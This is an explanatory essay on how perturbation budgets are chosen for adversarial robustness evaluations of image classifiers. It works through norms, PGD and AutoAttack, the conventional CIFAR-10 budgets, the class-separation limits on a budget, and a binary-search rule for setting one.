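# Choosing perturbation budgets for adversarial evaluation, and whether the chosen budgets keep images perceptually similar

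## What a perturbation budget is and what "similar" can mean

A perturbation budget, written as ε, is the largest change that an adversarial evaluation lets an attacker make to each input. The evaluation measures how often an image classifier, a model that gives each image one label from a fixed list, still answers correctly when an attacker alters the images. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to cause a mistake. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. People could not see the difference, but the classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer.

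### A four-pixel example

A two-by-two image has four grey pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The left column holds 120 and 200, and the right column holds 64 and 31. A toy model adds up each column and outputs "edge" if the left total exceeds the right by more than 230. Here the difference is 225, so the model outputs "no edge". An attacker raises the two left pixels by 2 and 6 and lowers the 64 by 3. The difference becomes 236 and the output changes to "edge", though no pixel has changed by more than 6 out of 255.

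Whether a perturbed image counts as a successful attack depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, include the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in it. Most evaluations of image classifiers assume that the attacker wants any wrong label and knows everything about the model. They differ in the attacker's capabilities, so in a narrower sense a threat model is a kind of change together with its budget. Both are choices, which *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) describes as a way to measure distance and a cut-off between small and large distances. Together they define the allowed set B(x, ε), which contains every image the attacker may reach from the original image x.

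With a budget of one step per pixel, the attacker can raise the difference between the columns by at most 4, to 229, which is too little to fool the toy model. With two steps per pixel, the difference can reach 233, which is enough. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain the weakness of real networks. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so changing each by one step could move a similar sum by 3,072, even though each change is tiny.

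The usual measure of a change is a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one size. The four common norms treat the attack above (+2, −3, +6) quite differently:

| Norm | What it measures | Changes of +2, −3, +6 | One change of +7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Largest single change | 6 | 7 |
| L2 | Euclidean length, here √(4 + 9 + 36) | 7 | 7 |
| L1 | Sum of absolute changes | 11 | 7 |
| L0 | Number of changed values | 3 | 1 |

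Papers usually divide brightness by 255 so that it runs from 0 to 1. The L∞ size of the first attack is then 6/255, or about 0.024, while its L0 size remains 3. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every value slightly, while an L0 budget lets the attacker replace a few values entirely, so a budget can't be interpreted without knowing its norm.

### How an evaluation measures robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images x for which a model gives the true label to every image in B(x, ε), the set of images within the attacker's budget. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models, note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators instead run an attack and measure the share of images the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper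 bound on robust accuracy because the attack may miss adversarial examples, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most common attack. It starts at a random point in the allowed set and computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the image raise the model's error fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, moves any value that has left the allowed set back to the edge, and repeats the cycle. With an L∞ budget of 8, for instance, a pixel value that began at 120 and has reached 131 goes back to 128. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 20 cycles in their hardest PGD test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

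They also built their defence on PGD. In adversarial training, the attack alters each batch of images first and the model learns from the altered versions. The aim is to find model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over z in B(x, ε) of L(θ, z, y) ],

where L is the training loss and y the true label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the defender's. With ordinary training, which produces what researchers call a standard model, their network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. With adversarial training at L∞ 8/255 it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the 20-cycle attack.

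However, a single PGD run can be misleading. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to PGD's fixed step size and to the usual loss, whose gradients can be too close to zero to guide the attack when a model is very confident. They proposed AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and an attack that needs no gradients. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, it found lower accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a widely accepted protocol.

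### Why the size of the budget matters

A strong attack does not help if the budget is wrong. At ε = 0 the attacker can do nothing and robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Slightly above zero almost every model still looks robust, and the test cannot separate a defended model from a standard one. (One way to avoid this is a binary search for the smallest budget that defeats a standard model.)

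A very large budget makes the test just as uninformative, because the attacker can erase the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image solid grey. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that used a one-step attack and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. No classifier could achieve that accuracy against a competent attacker.

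Images become unrecognizable well before the L∞ budget reaches 0.5, at a level that depends on the data set. Carlini and colleagues observe that L∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognizable, whereas people can often read MNIST's handwritten digits at 0.3. Nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so the strong contrast keeps the digits legible under more noise.

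Between these extremes, the reported accuracy depends heavily on ε. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack results for CIFAR-100, a version of the data set with 100 classes. A network trained against PGD had an accuracy of 23.8% at L∞ 8/255, 15.6% at 12/255, 10.9% at 16/255 and 4.1% at 32/255. A network trained with N-FGSM instead was only about one percentage point less accurate at 8/255, but its accuracy fell to zero at 32/255. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) found in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* that the more robust of two defences at one budget could be the less robust at another.

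### Unnoticeable, similar, or the same label

Some claim about people should limit the size of a budget, but papers differ on which claim. Dong and colleagues restrict the attacker to small changes because the usual assumption is that human eyes cannot tell an adversarial example from its original. Mądry and colleagues want the set of allowed perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity". RobustBench uses thresholds from earlier work on the grounds that the true label should stay the same. An image can meet one of these standards and fail another, though authors often treat them as interchangeable.

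The strictest standard is that nobody notices the change. Whether people notice depends on the image and on viewing conditions, such as how long they may look and whether they have a reason to search for differences (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*). Researchers can test this standard by asking people. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 participants viewed clean images and images attacked at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and judged whether each one contained a perturbation.

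Similarity is looser and comes in degrees. A photograph with faint but visible grain may still look much like the original. The perceptually similar set S(x) contains all images that people perceive as the same as x or similar to it, and a budget meets this standard if B(x, ε) lies inside S(x). No formula yields S(x), so *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead uses LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations for two images. Such a score is evidence only about measured distortion. For this reason, *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, does not call its changes of 8/255 to 32/255 imperceptible, and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) applies the same caution to its results.

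Under the remaining standard, a changed image counts as similar as long as people still give it the same label. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, proposes defining adversarial examples as images that the model misclassifies after a change that preserves the true label, however visible that change is.

A change that nobody can notice preserves the label, but some noticeable changes do too. Gilmer and colleagues showed this on MNIST with the defended model of Mądry and colleagues, which keeps 89.3% accuracy under a strong PGD attack at L∞ 0.3. They let the attacker overwrite the background, meaning every pixel more than two pixels away from the ink. The images were visibly different and the digits were still readable, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. The changes were so large in every norm that a budget wide enough to include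 them would also admit images of other digits. Similar images can also have different labels, since one short stroke can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7 while leaving most of the image unchanged.

Norms do not track any of these standards closely. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look similar. Shifting a black-and-white drawing by one pixel changes some values along its edges from 0 to 1. The shift therefore has an L∞ size of 1, the largest possible, although few viewers would notice it. Conversely, Borji notes that removing a few important edges can change what people see while keeping the norm of the perturbation small.

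### Do real attackers need to be subtle?

Gilmer and colleagues used the background attack to support a broader complaint. They counted well over fifty defence papers in which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may add only a change of limited norm. They looked for a real system that would justify these rules on security grounds, one where the attacker needs the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original to people, but found none.

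In one of their examples, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, although papers often motivate small changes with a subtly altered sign. In another, a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright filter, but viewers will put up with odd cropping. A spammer builds an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Some attackers can submit unaltered images until the model errs. Adversarial training can make this easier because it can raise the error rate on clean images, which rose from 4.8% to 12.7% in the CIFAR-10 results above. Borji adds that when systems process millions of images, nobody is watching the input to notice a visible change.

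Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 critique, partly disagreed with it in its notes, arguing that work on small changes can be useful basic research. The critique also explains that norm limits in the 2014 paper were meant as a toy problem that is easy to score, because an image very close to a labelled one can be given the same label. The hope was that solutions would carry over to harder problems, but by 2018 they seemed not to.

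Researchers who defend norm limits usually concede most of this. Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, call the norm-limited threat model "highly limited" and say that passing it does not imply safety against realistic attackers, but they argue that failing it almost certainly implies failure against them. Croce and colleagues likewise describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, repeat the point and add that a fixed norm limit lets researchers compare methods numerically. They also observe that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved.

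If a realistic attacker can make every change in B(x, ε) and others besides, then accuracy against that attacker cannot be higher than robust accuracy at ε. This requires an attacker who controls individual pixel values, which is true of someone who uploads a file but doubtful for someone who puts stickers on a road sign. For a minimum test, the changes can be visible, but every image in the allowed set must keep its true label, because otherwise the test marks a model wrong for correctly classifying the changed image. Even this same-label standard is open to question at the common budget of L∞ 8/255, where *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks "not infrequently" affected human perception in a similar way to the model's.

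## Conventional budgets and what geometry says about them

Most evaluations on CIFAR-10 use a budget of 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 or, less often, 12 in L1. Papers seldom justify these values. They usually cite earlier papers that used them, and those often give no reason either.

### Where the values come from

The L∞ value goes back at least to Mądry and colleagues, who used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. Some later papers rounded 8/255 to 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. One of these papers introduced TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a model's predictions on a clean image and on its attacked version. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) followed the Mądry and TRADES papers and also used 0.031. The RobustBench website has notes about the difference beside six CIFAR-10 entries, including TRADES.

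For MNIST, *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) kept 0.3 in L∞ and added budgets of 2 in L2 and 10 in L1. For CIFAR-10, it used 4/255 in L∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) in L1. A few months later, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) used the same three MNIST budgets. For CIFAR-10, it used 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, and the main text gives no reason for these sizes.

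The L1 budget of 12 may come from Schott and colleagues, who let an L0 attacker replace 12 values and whose MNIST results Maini and colleagues reprint. Maini and colleagues note that an L1 attacker is strictly stronger than an L0 attacker with the same budget, since no value can change by more than 1. But they do not link their budget to the earlier one, and the match could be a coincidence.

The convention is less settled for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Croce and colleagues set a budget of 4/255 for it. Yang and colleagues used 0.005, or about 1.3/255, on Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class version, again following an earlier paper.

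| Data set | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (sometimes 0.1) | 2 (sometimes 1.5) | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (sometimes 4/255) | 0.5 | 12 (sometimes 7.8) |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (0.005 on the nine-class version) | – | – |

### How the values spread

Croce and colleagues fixed the RobustBench budgets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, values they took from earlier work. They did not set up an L1 leaderboard. The introductory example for the RobustBench software package also evaluates a CIFAR-10 model at 8/255.

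*Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes, 2022) tests whether networks designed by evolutionary search resist attacks without any defence. It takes its budgets of 8/255 and 0.5 from previous work, citing RobustBench, and does not justify them further. Most of the networks fell below 0.25% accuracy at each budget. The exception was a network called DENSER, which kept 18.1% accuracy at L2 0.5 even after ten random restarts of the attack. A stronger attack might have lowered this accuracy further, but a borrowed budget may not defeat every undefended model.

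Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) continue this practice in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. They call an L∞ budget of 8/255 the standard setting and use it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, along with an L2 budget of 128/255 (0.502), but do not argue for either value. They depart from the convention only by also testing smaller L∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 6/255.

A paper can also borrow a budget that was set for different images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, attacked 32-by-32-pixel medical images at 4/255, which they describe as commonly used for image data. They cite the RobustBench paper, which uses 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for 32-by-32 images. Even at the smaller budget, standard models scored at most 0.04% under AutoAttack, while adversarially trained models scored between 57% and 74%. Mouton and colleagues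 also say that the attacked images would look unchanged to a trained radiologist, but the experiments they describe test only models.

A shared budget makes scores comparable, and by 2021 RobustBench had collected more than 120 evaluations. The CIFAR-10 budgets are also large enough to defeat a standard model. On the RobustBench leaderboards, one with 94.78% clean accuracy falls to 0.00% at both 8/255 and L2 0.5. However, repeated use of a budget adds no evidence about human perception.

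### Converting one norm into another

The three CIFAR-10 budgets look unrelated because they are in different units. Two inequalities put them on one scale. Write δ for the change to an image with d values, and δᵢ for the change to value number i. No δᵢ is larger in size than ‖δ‖∞, so the d squares add up to at most d times ‖δ‖∞². Taking the square root gives

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞.

The second inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry, add up the products, and the total is at most the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. Let one list hold the sizes |δᵢ| and the other hold d ones, which has length √d. Then

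‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ| · 1 ≤ √d ‖δ‖₂.

Both sides are equal when every value changes by the same amount. If only one value changes, all three norms are equal.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4. If an attacker moves every value by the full 8/255, or about 0.0314, the change has an L2 norm of 55.4 × 0.0314 = 1.74, which is about three and a half times the usual L2 budget. Its L1 norm is 3,072 × 0.0314 = 96.4, which is eight times the usual L1 budget.

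Conversely, an attacker who spreads an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly changes each value by 0.5 / 55.4 = 0.009, or 2.3/255. An L1 budget of 12, spread the same way, allows 12 / 3,072 = 0.0039 per value, just under 1/255. An 8-bit file cannot record that change, because it stores values in steps of 1/255 and the budget covers only 3,060 steps for the image's 3,072 values.

The largest L2 change that an L∞ budget allows also depends on image size. ImageNet images are commonly 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 values. The square root of that is 388, so an L∞ budget of 4/255 allows an L2 change of up to 6.1. This is three and a half times the largest L2 change for CIFAR-10, even though the L∞ budget is half as large.

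### Spread-out and concentrated changes

An even change is the gentlest way to spend an L2 or L1 budget, measured by how far any single value moves. The attacker can also put the whole budget in one place:

| Budget (3,072 values) | Even change per value | Largest change to one value | Largest L2 size | Largest L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| L2 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 127.5/255 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
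| L1 12 | 1.0/255 | 255/255 | 3.46 | 12 |

The 3.46 is √12, the L2 size of a change that moves twelve values across their full range. A colour pixel has three values, so an L1 budget of 12 can turn four black pixels white. An L2 budget of 0.5 is too small to turn even one black pixel white, which takes √3, or 1.73. It can shift all three values of one pixel by 74/255, which clearly changes the pixel's shade. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows neither change, but it does allow faint noise over the whole image.

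Attack algorithms tend towards these extremes. Under L∞, an attack raises the model's error fastest by moving every value by the full step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under L1, it does so by putting the whole step into the single value with the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh found this too slow to be useful because each iteration changes only one value. Their own L1 attack changes many values at once, and in training they varied the share of values changed between those with the top 0.5% and the top 20% of gradients.

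The norm and the budget therefore do not determine what an attacked image looks like. An L1 budget of 12 allows both a tint of less than one brightness step and four white dots on a black background. A claim that this budget keeps images similar has to hold for both.

### Budgets in several norms

If one allowed set lies inside another, a model that resists every change in the larger set also resists every change in the smaller one, so testing on the smaller set cannot reveal a new weakness. Researchers who want to test several kinds of change therefore need budgets for which no allowed set contains another.

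For CIFAR-10, the conventional budgets of 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1 define three sets of allowed changes, none of which contains another. An L2 ball (all changes up to a given L2 size) contains the L∞ ball only if its radius is at least 1.74, and fits inside it only if its radius is at most 8/255, or 0.031. The L2 budget of 0.5 lies between these limits. An L1 ball would need a radius of 96.4 to contain the L∞ ball and 27.7 to contain the L2 ball, so 12 is too small for either. It is also too large to fit inside them, since it allows changes of up to 255/255 in one value and up to 3.46 in L2.

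Tramèr and Boneh give no rule for choosing their budgets, but their budgets have the same property. An MNIST image has 784 values, so a perturbation within their L∞ budget of 0.3 can have an L2 size of 8.4 and an L1 size of 235, far beyond their limits of 2 and 10. Conversely, both of those limits allow an attacker to change one pixel by much more than 0.3. They say that L∞ and L1 balls have a "near-empty intersection", which must refer to how little volume the balls share, since both contain the original image and everything very close to it. On CIFAR-10, a random change within their L∞ budget of 4/255 moves each value by 2/255 on average, so its L1 size is about 24, three times their L1 budget.

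They also proved that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to the other. In their model of the data, each example has the label +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label. Many weak features each lean towards it by only a small amount η, but together they are informative. An L∞ attacker with budget 2η can make all the weak features lean towards the wrong label while barely changing the strong one. An L1 attacker with budget 2 can reverse the strong feature without changing the weak ones.

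If an example's strong feature points to +1 and its weak features point to −1, it could be a +1 example after the L∞ attack or a −1 example after the L1 attack, with no way to distinguish the two. Either label is right in one case and wrong in the other, so the accuracies against the two attacks add up to at most 100%. No classifier can therefore average more than 50% across the two attacks, which is the same as always guessing one label.

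Results on real images are less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, and it kept 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks but only 16.4% under L1 attacks. Their network trained against L1 kept 66.2% under L1 and 53.4% under L∞. A network trained on whichever attack was worse for each image kept 61.1% against an attacker who could choose between the two.

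Maini and colleagues' results also show that robustness can carry over between perturbation sets when neither contains the other. Their network trained at L∞ 0.03 had 57.3% accuracy at L2 0.5, close to the 61.6% of a network trained for L2, but only 16.0% at L1 12. The L2 network had only 28.3% accuracy at L∞ 0.03. Robustness is guaranteed to carry over from a larger set to a smaller one it contains, but in other cases it has to be measured.

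Tramèr and Boneh found that the MNIST network Mądry and colleagues had trained at L∞ 0.3 has filters that respond only to brightness above 0.3 or above 0.7. Because MNIST images are nearly all black and white, a change of at most 0.3 almost never switches such a filter on or off, but L1 and L2 attacks can change a few pixels by more than that. Tramèr and Boneh's own network, trained at the same L∞ budget, kept 91.1% accuracy under L∞ attacks but only about 12% under L1 and L2 attacks. A high score at L∞ 0.3 on MNIST therefore partly reflects a shortcut suited to this budget and data set.

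Separate budgets also leave out attacks that combine perturbation types. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who uses, for example, 40% of the L∞ budget and 60% of the L1 budget on the same image. They proved that for linear classifiers, mixing gives no advantage over choosing one norm. On CIFAR-10, mixing lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing L∞ noise with small rotations and shifts lowered another network's accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%.

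### The limit that the data impose

Under any norm, a budget ε is too large for perfect robust accuracy if two images from different classes are less than 2ε apart. For example, if a dog photograph and a cat photograph are that close, the image halfway between them lies within ε of both, so any label a classifier gives it is wrong for one of the two. If every dog photograph is instead more than 2ε from every cat photograph, an image within ε of a dog photograph is more than ε from every cat photograph. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest photograph then labels every image within the budget correctly.

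Yang and colleagues proved the second half of this argument using a smooth function of the distances to each class. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) also covers the first half, treating a separation of 2ε as a necessary condition for robustness at ε. The budget can therefore be at most half the smallest distance between classes.

To find that limit, Yang and colleagues compared every image with its nearest neighbour of another class in four data sets, one of them SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. All distances are in L∞:

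| Data set | ε they used | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

All four of their budgets are below the limit, and so is the more common MNIST budget of 0.3. A budget of 16/255 on SVHN or 32/255 on CIFAR-10 would exceed it. Exceeding the limit would not make the whole test meaningless, because the limit comes from the closest pair of images in different classes, and most images are further from other classes.

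The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet depend on minor data cleaning. One SVHN training image appears twice, labelled 1 and 5, so the smallest distance between classes is zero in the raw data. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training examples to obtain 0.094. Restricted ImageNet contains three duplicated images with the labels cat and dog, and two very noisy images.

They also trained networks with access to the test images, which shows what a network can represent but can't measure real performance. On CIFAR-10, such a network reached 99.99% adversarial accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The best entry on RobustBench in 2021, trained without the test images, reached 66.56% at 8/255. The low scores of real defences at this budget are therefore not due to conflicting labels in the data.

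The measured L∞ distances are less informative about L2 and L1. The L2 or L1 distance between two images is never smaller than their L∞ distance, so CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are also at least 0.212 apart in L2. This guarantees separation only for L2 budgets up to 0.106, well below the budget of 0.5. The true L2 distances are probably much larger, but the L∞ distances are not enough to establish that.

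### Why separation does not protect labels

A budget below half the class distance does not necessarily preserve the true label, because the distance is measured only between photographs in the data set. The measurement leaves out other images that a person would call a cat, and images that a person could not identify at all. Yang and colleagues warn that a finite sample does not determine the distances in the underlying distribution. Adding photographs to a data set can only lower the smallest distance or leave it unchanged.

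L∞ distance is also a poor guide here because it depends only on the pixel value that differs most. The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.212 means that any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54/255 in at least one pixel value. Two unrelated photographs nearly always differ that much somewhere, because one has a highlight where the other has a shadow.

An image might show a grey bird of brightness 128 against a sky of brightness 112. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can darken the bird by 8 and brighten the sky by 8, so that both become 120 and the bird disappears. The result may still be far from every cat photograph in the data, because each of those has a very bright or very dark spot. The nearest-photograph rule would then still label the image "bird", and the evaluation would count that as correct, although a person would see an empty grey square.

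Most photographs have more contrast than this, but at larger budgets the problem does not depend on low contrast. Carlini and colleagues observed that L∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable. That is slightly less than 0.212, the distance between the closest pair of differently labelled training images, so an attacker can make most images unrecognizable even with a budget below the minimum distance between classes. At 8/255, the distances between classes don't show how many attacked images people would still label correctly, and only experiments with people can measure that.

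## Searching for the budget that defeats a standard model

The distances between photographs set an upper limit on the budget, but they don't determine which value to use below it. To choose a value, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attacked a standard model at different budgets and took the smallest one at which its accuracy fell below 1%. They did this for six kinds of change, then used the six budgets to test five published defences.

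The rule takes up one sentence of the paper, which is mostly about the gap between a model's measured robustness and its actual robustness. That gap depends partly on whether people see the images within the budget as similar.

### From true risk to measured risk

Xia and colleagues work with risk, the share of test images on which the attacker succeeds, which is one minus robust accuracy. The true risk lets the attacker use every image in the perceptually similar set S(x):

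R₁ = average of [ max over z in S(x) of ℓ₀₁(f(z), y) ].

Here f is the model, y is the true label, and ℓ₀₁ is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Since S(x) has no formula, nobody can compute R₁. Evaluators reach a number they can compute by making three compromises, and each one can add an error:

| Risk | Images the attacker may use | What the attacker maximizes | How the attacker finds the maximum | Error added |
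|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | S(x) | 0-1 loss | exactly | – |
| R₂ | B(x, ε) | 0-1 loss | exactly | E₁ = R₁ − R₂ |
| R₃ | B(x, ε) | a substitute loss | exactly | E₂ = R₂ − R₃ |
| R₄ | B(x, ε) | a substitute loss | with a real attack, such as PGD | E₃ = R₃ − R₄ |

The total gap R₁ − R₄ is the sum of the three errors.

Attackers need a substitute for the 0-1 loss because it jumps between two values and gives them no gradient to follow. They usually use cross-entropy, which grows as the model's confidence in the true class shrinks. Suppose that for one changed image, the model assigns 40% confidence to the true class and 30% to each of two other classes. For a second changed image, it assigns 45% to the true class and 50% to a single wrong class. Maximizing cross-entropy selects the first image (0.92 against 0.80), although the model misclassifies only the second. Xia and colleagues call this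 a gradient trap. In the ten failed attacks that had raised the loss most on an adversarially trained network, they found that confidence was spread over several classes with none dominant.

They treat all three errors as shortfalls, but E₃ can be negative. In the example above, an attack that stops short of the highest loss might land on the second image and succeed. The sum E₂ + E₃ can't be negative, because no attack can find a misclassified image in B(x, ε) if none exists.

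For E₁, they argue that B(x, ε) is in general a proper subset of S(x), so R₂ is smaller than R₁ and evaluations understate the risk. A real attacker can use any image that stays concealed, such as one with slightly shifted pixels, even if it lies outside the norm budget. They sketch a two-class example in which R₂ is 0 and R₁ is 1. They propose using several allowed sets, losses and attacks, and counting an image as robust only if the attack fails in every combination.

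### The rule and its six budgets

Each allowed set needs a budget. Xia and colleagues trained VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer network, on CIFAR-10 without any defence. They then used "binary search increasing from 0" to find the budget that first brought its accuracy below 0.01. Three of their allowed sets limit changes to pixel values:

| Norm | Searched budget | Spread evenly over 3,072 values | Conventional budget | Searched ÷ conventional |
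|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.024 | 6.1/255 | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.77 |
| L2 | 0.78 | 3.6/255 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| L1 | 30.5 | 2.5/255 | 12 | 2.54 |

The other three limit how far pixels may move, with budgets of 0.019 in L∞, 8.55 in L1 and 0.38 in L2. The main text gives no unit for them. The experiments used PyTorch, whose standard resampling function has coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image. If the budgets use that scale, 0.019 is about 0.3 of a pixel on a 32-pixel-wide image.

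Under this rule, each of the six budgets is just large enough to defeat the same model, which makes them comparable in that respect. By that measure, the conventional L∞ budget is larger than necessary and the conventional L1 budget is too small. The L1 budget of 30.5 differs most from convention. It lets an attacker turn ten black pixels white, while the usual budget of 12 allows four. The L2 budget of 0.78 lets an attacker shift all three values of one pixel by 115/255, up from 74/255 under the conventional budget.

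### Running the search

A full version of the search could run like this:

1. Start with a small budget and double it until accuracy falls below 1%. Call this last budget "high" and the one before it "low".
2. Attack every test image with the budget halfway between low and high.
3. If accuracy is below 1%, make this budget the new high. Otherwise, make it the new low.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until low and high are close enough, then return high.

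This example uses an invented accuracy curve. The standard model has 93% accuracy on clean images, and each additional 1/255 of L∞ budget halves its accuracy, so A(ε) = 93% / 2^ε, where ε is measured in units of 1/255.

| Budget tested (in 1/255) | Accuracy | Low and high afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.5% | – |
| 2 | 23.3% | – |
| 4 | 5.8% | – |
| 8 | 0.36% | 4 and 8 |
| 6 | 1.45% | 6 and 8 |
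| 7 | 0.73% | 6 and 7 |
| 6.5 | 1.03% | 6.5 and 7 |
| 6.75 | 0.86% | 6.5 and 6.75 |
| 6.625 | 0.94% | 6.5 and 6.625 |

The search returns 6.625/255, or 0.026, while the invented curve crosses 1% at 6.54/255. The search took nine attacks on the whole test set. Increasing the budget from zero in steps of 0.125/255 would have taken 53.

### The budget as a percentile

The budget that defeats a standard model depends on how far images lie from the model's decision boundaries. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε instead of measuring it at one value, and *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* describes the resulting curve as the distribution of the shortest distances from images to those boundaries.

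Let r(x) be the minimum adversarial distance, the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify x, with r(x) = 0 if the model already misclassifies it. An attacker with budget ε can succeed on x exactly when r(x) ≤ ε. The model therefore stays correct exactly when r(x) > ε, and averaging over images gives

A(ε) = Pr( r(x) > ε ).

Accuracy below 0.01 means that more than 99% of images have r(x) ≤ ε, so the smallest budget that achieves it is the 99th percentile of r(x).

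The 1% of images that are hardest to attack therefore determine the budget. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so fewer than 100 must survive, and the budget equals the 100th largest distance. If a change in training halved the distances of the other 9,900 images, the budget would stay the same. The budget is also much larger than an attacker needs to fool the model on a typical image. On the invented curve, half of the images already fail at 0.9/255, and the rule returns a budget about seven times as large.

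### What moves the percentile

A weak attack overstates a model's accuracy under attack, so the search returns too large a budget. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports an extreme case in which PGD, at L∞ 8/255, left a CIFAR-10 network trained with an unusual loss at 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the network's outputs by a million, which changes none of its answers, reduced its accuracy under PGD to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it further to 2.5%. FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that looks for the smallest successful change, left 0.3%. A search with a 1% accuracy threshold would have accepted 8/255 only if it used FAB.

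*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that earlier L1 versions of PGD handle the limits of the pixel range only approximately, so they miss part of the allowed set. At an L1 budget of 12, one network trained against L∞ changes had 14.2% accuracy under an older attack and 8.0% under the paper's attack, with the same number of iterations.

Xia and colleagues don't name the attack they used in their search. In their experiment on gradient traps, they ran PGD with a step size of ε/K, where K is the number of steps. With this step size, a pixel value reaches the edge of the allowed set only if all K steps push it in the same direction. If eight of ten steps push it up and two push it down, it moves by only six tenths of the budget. If they used this attack in their search, their budgets are probably somewhat too large, although standard models are so easy to fool that the L∞ budget may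 not have been affected much.

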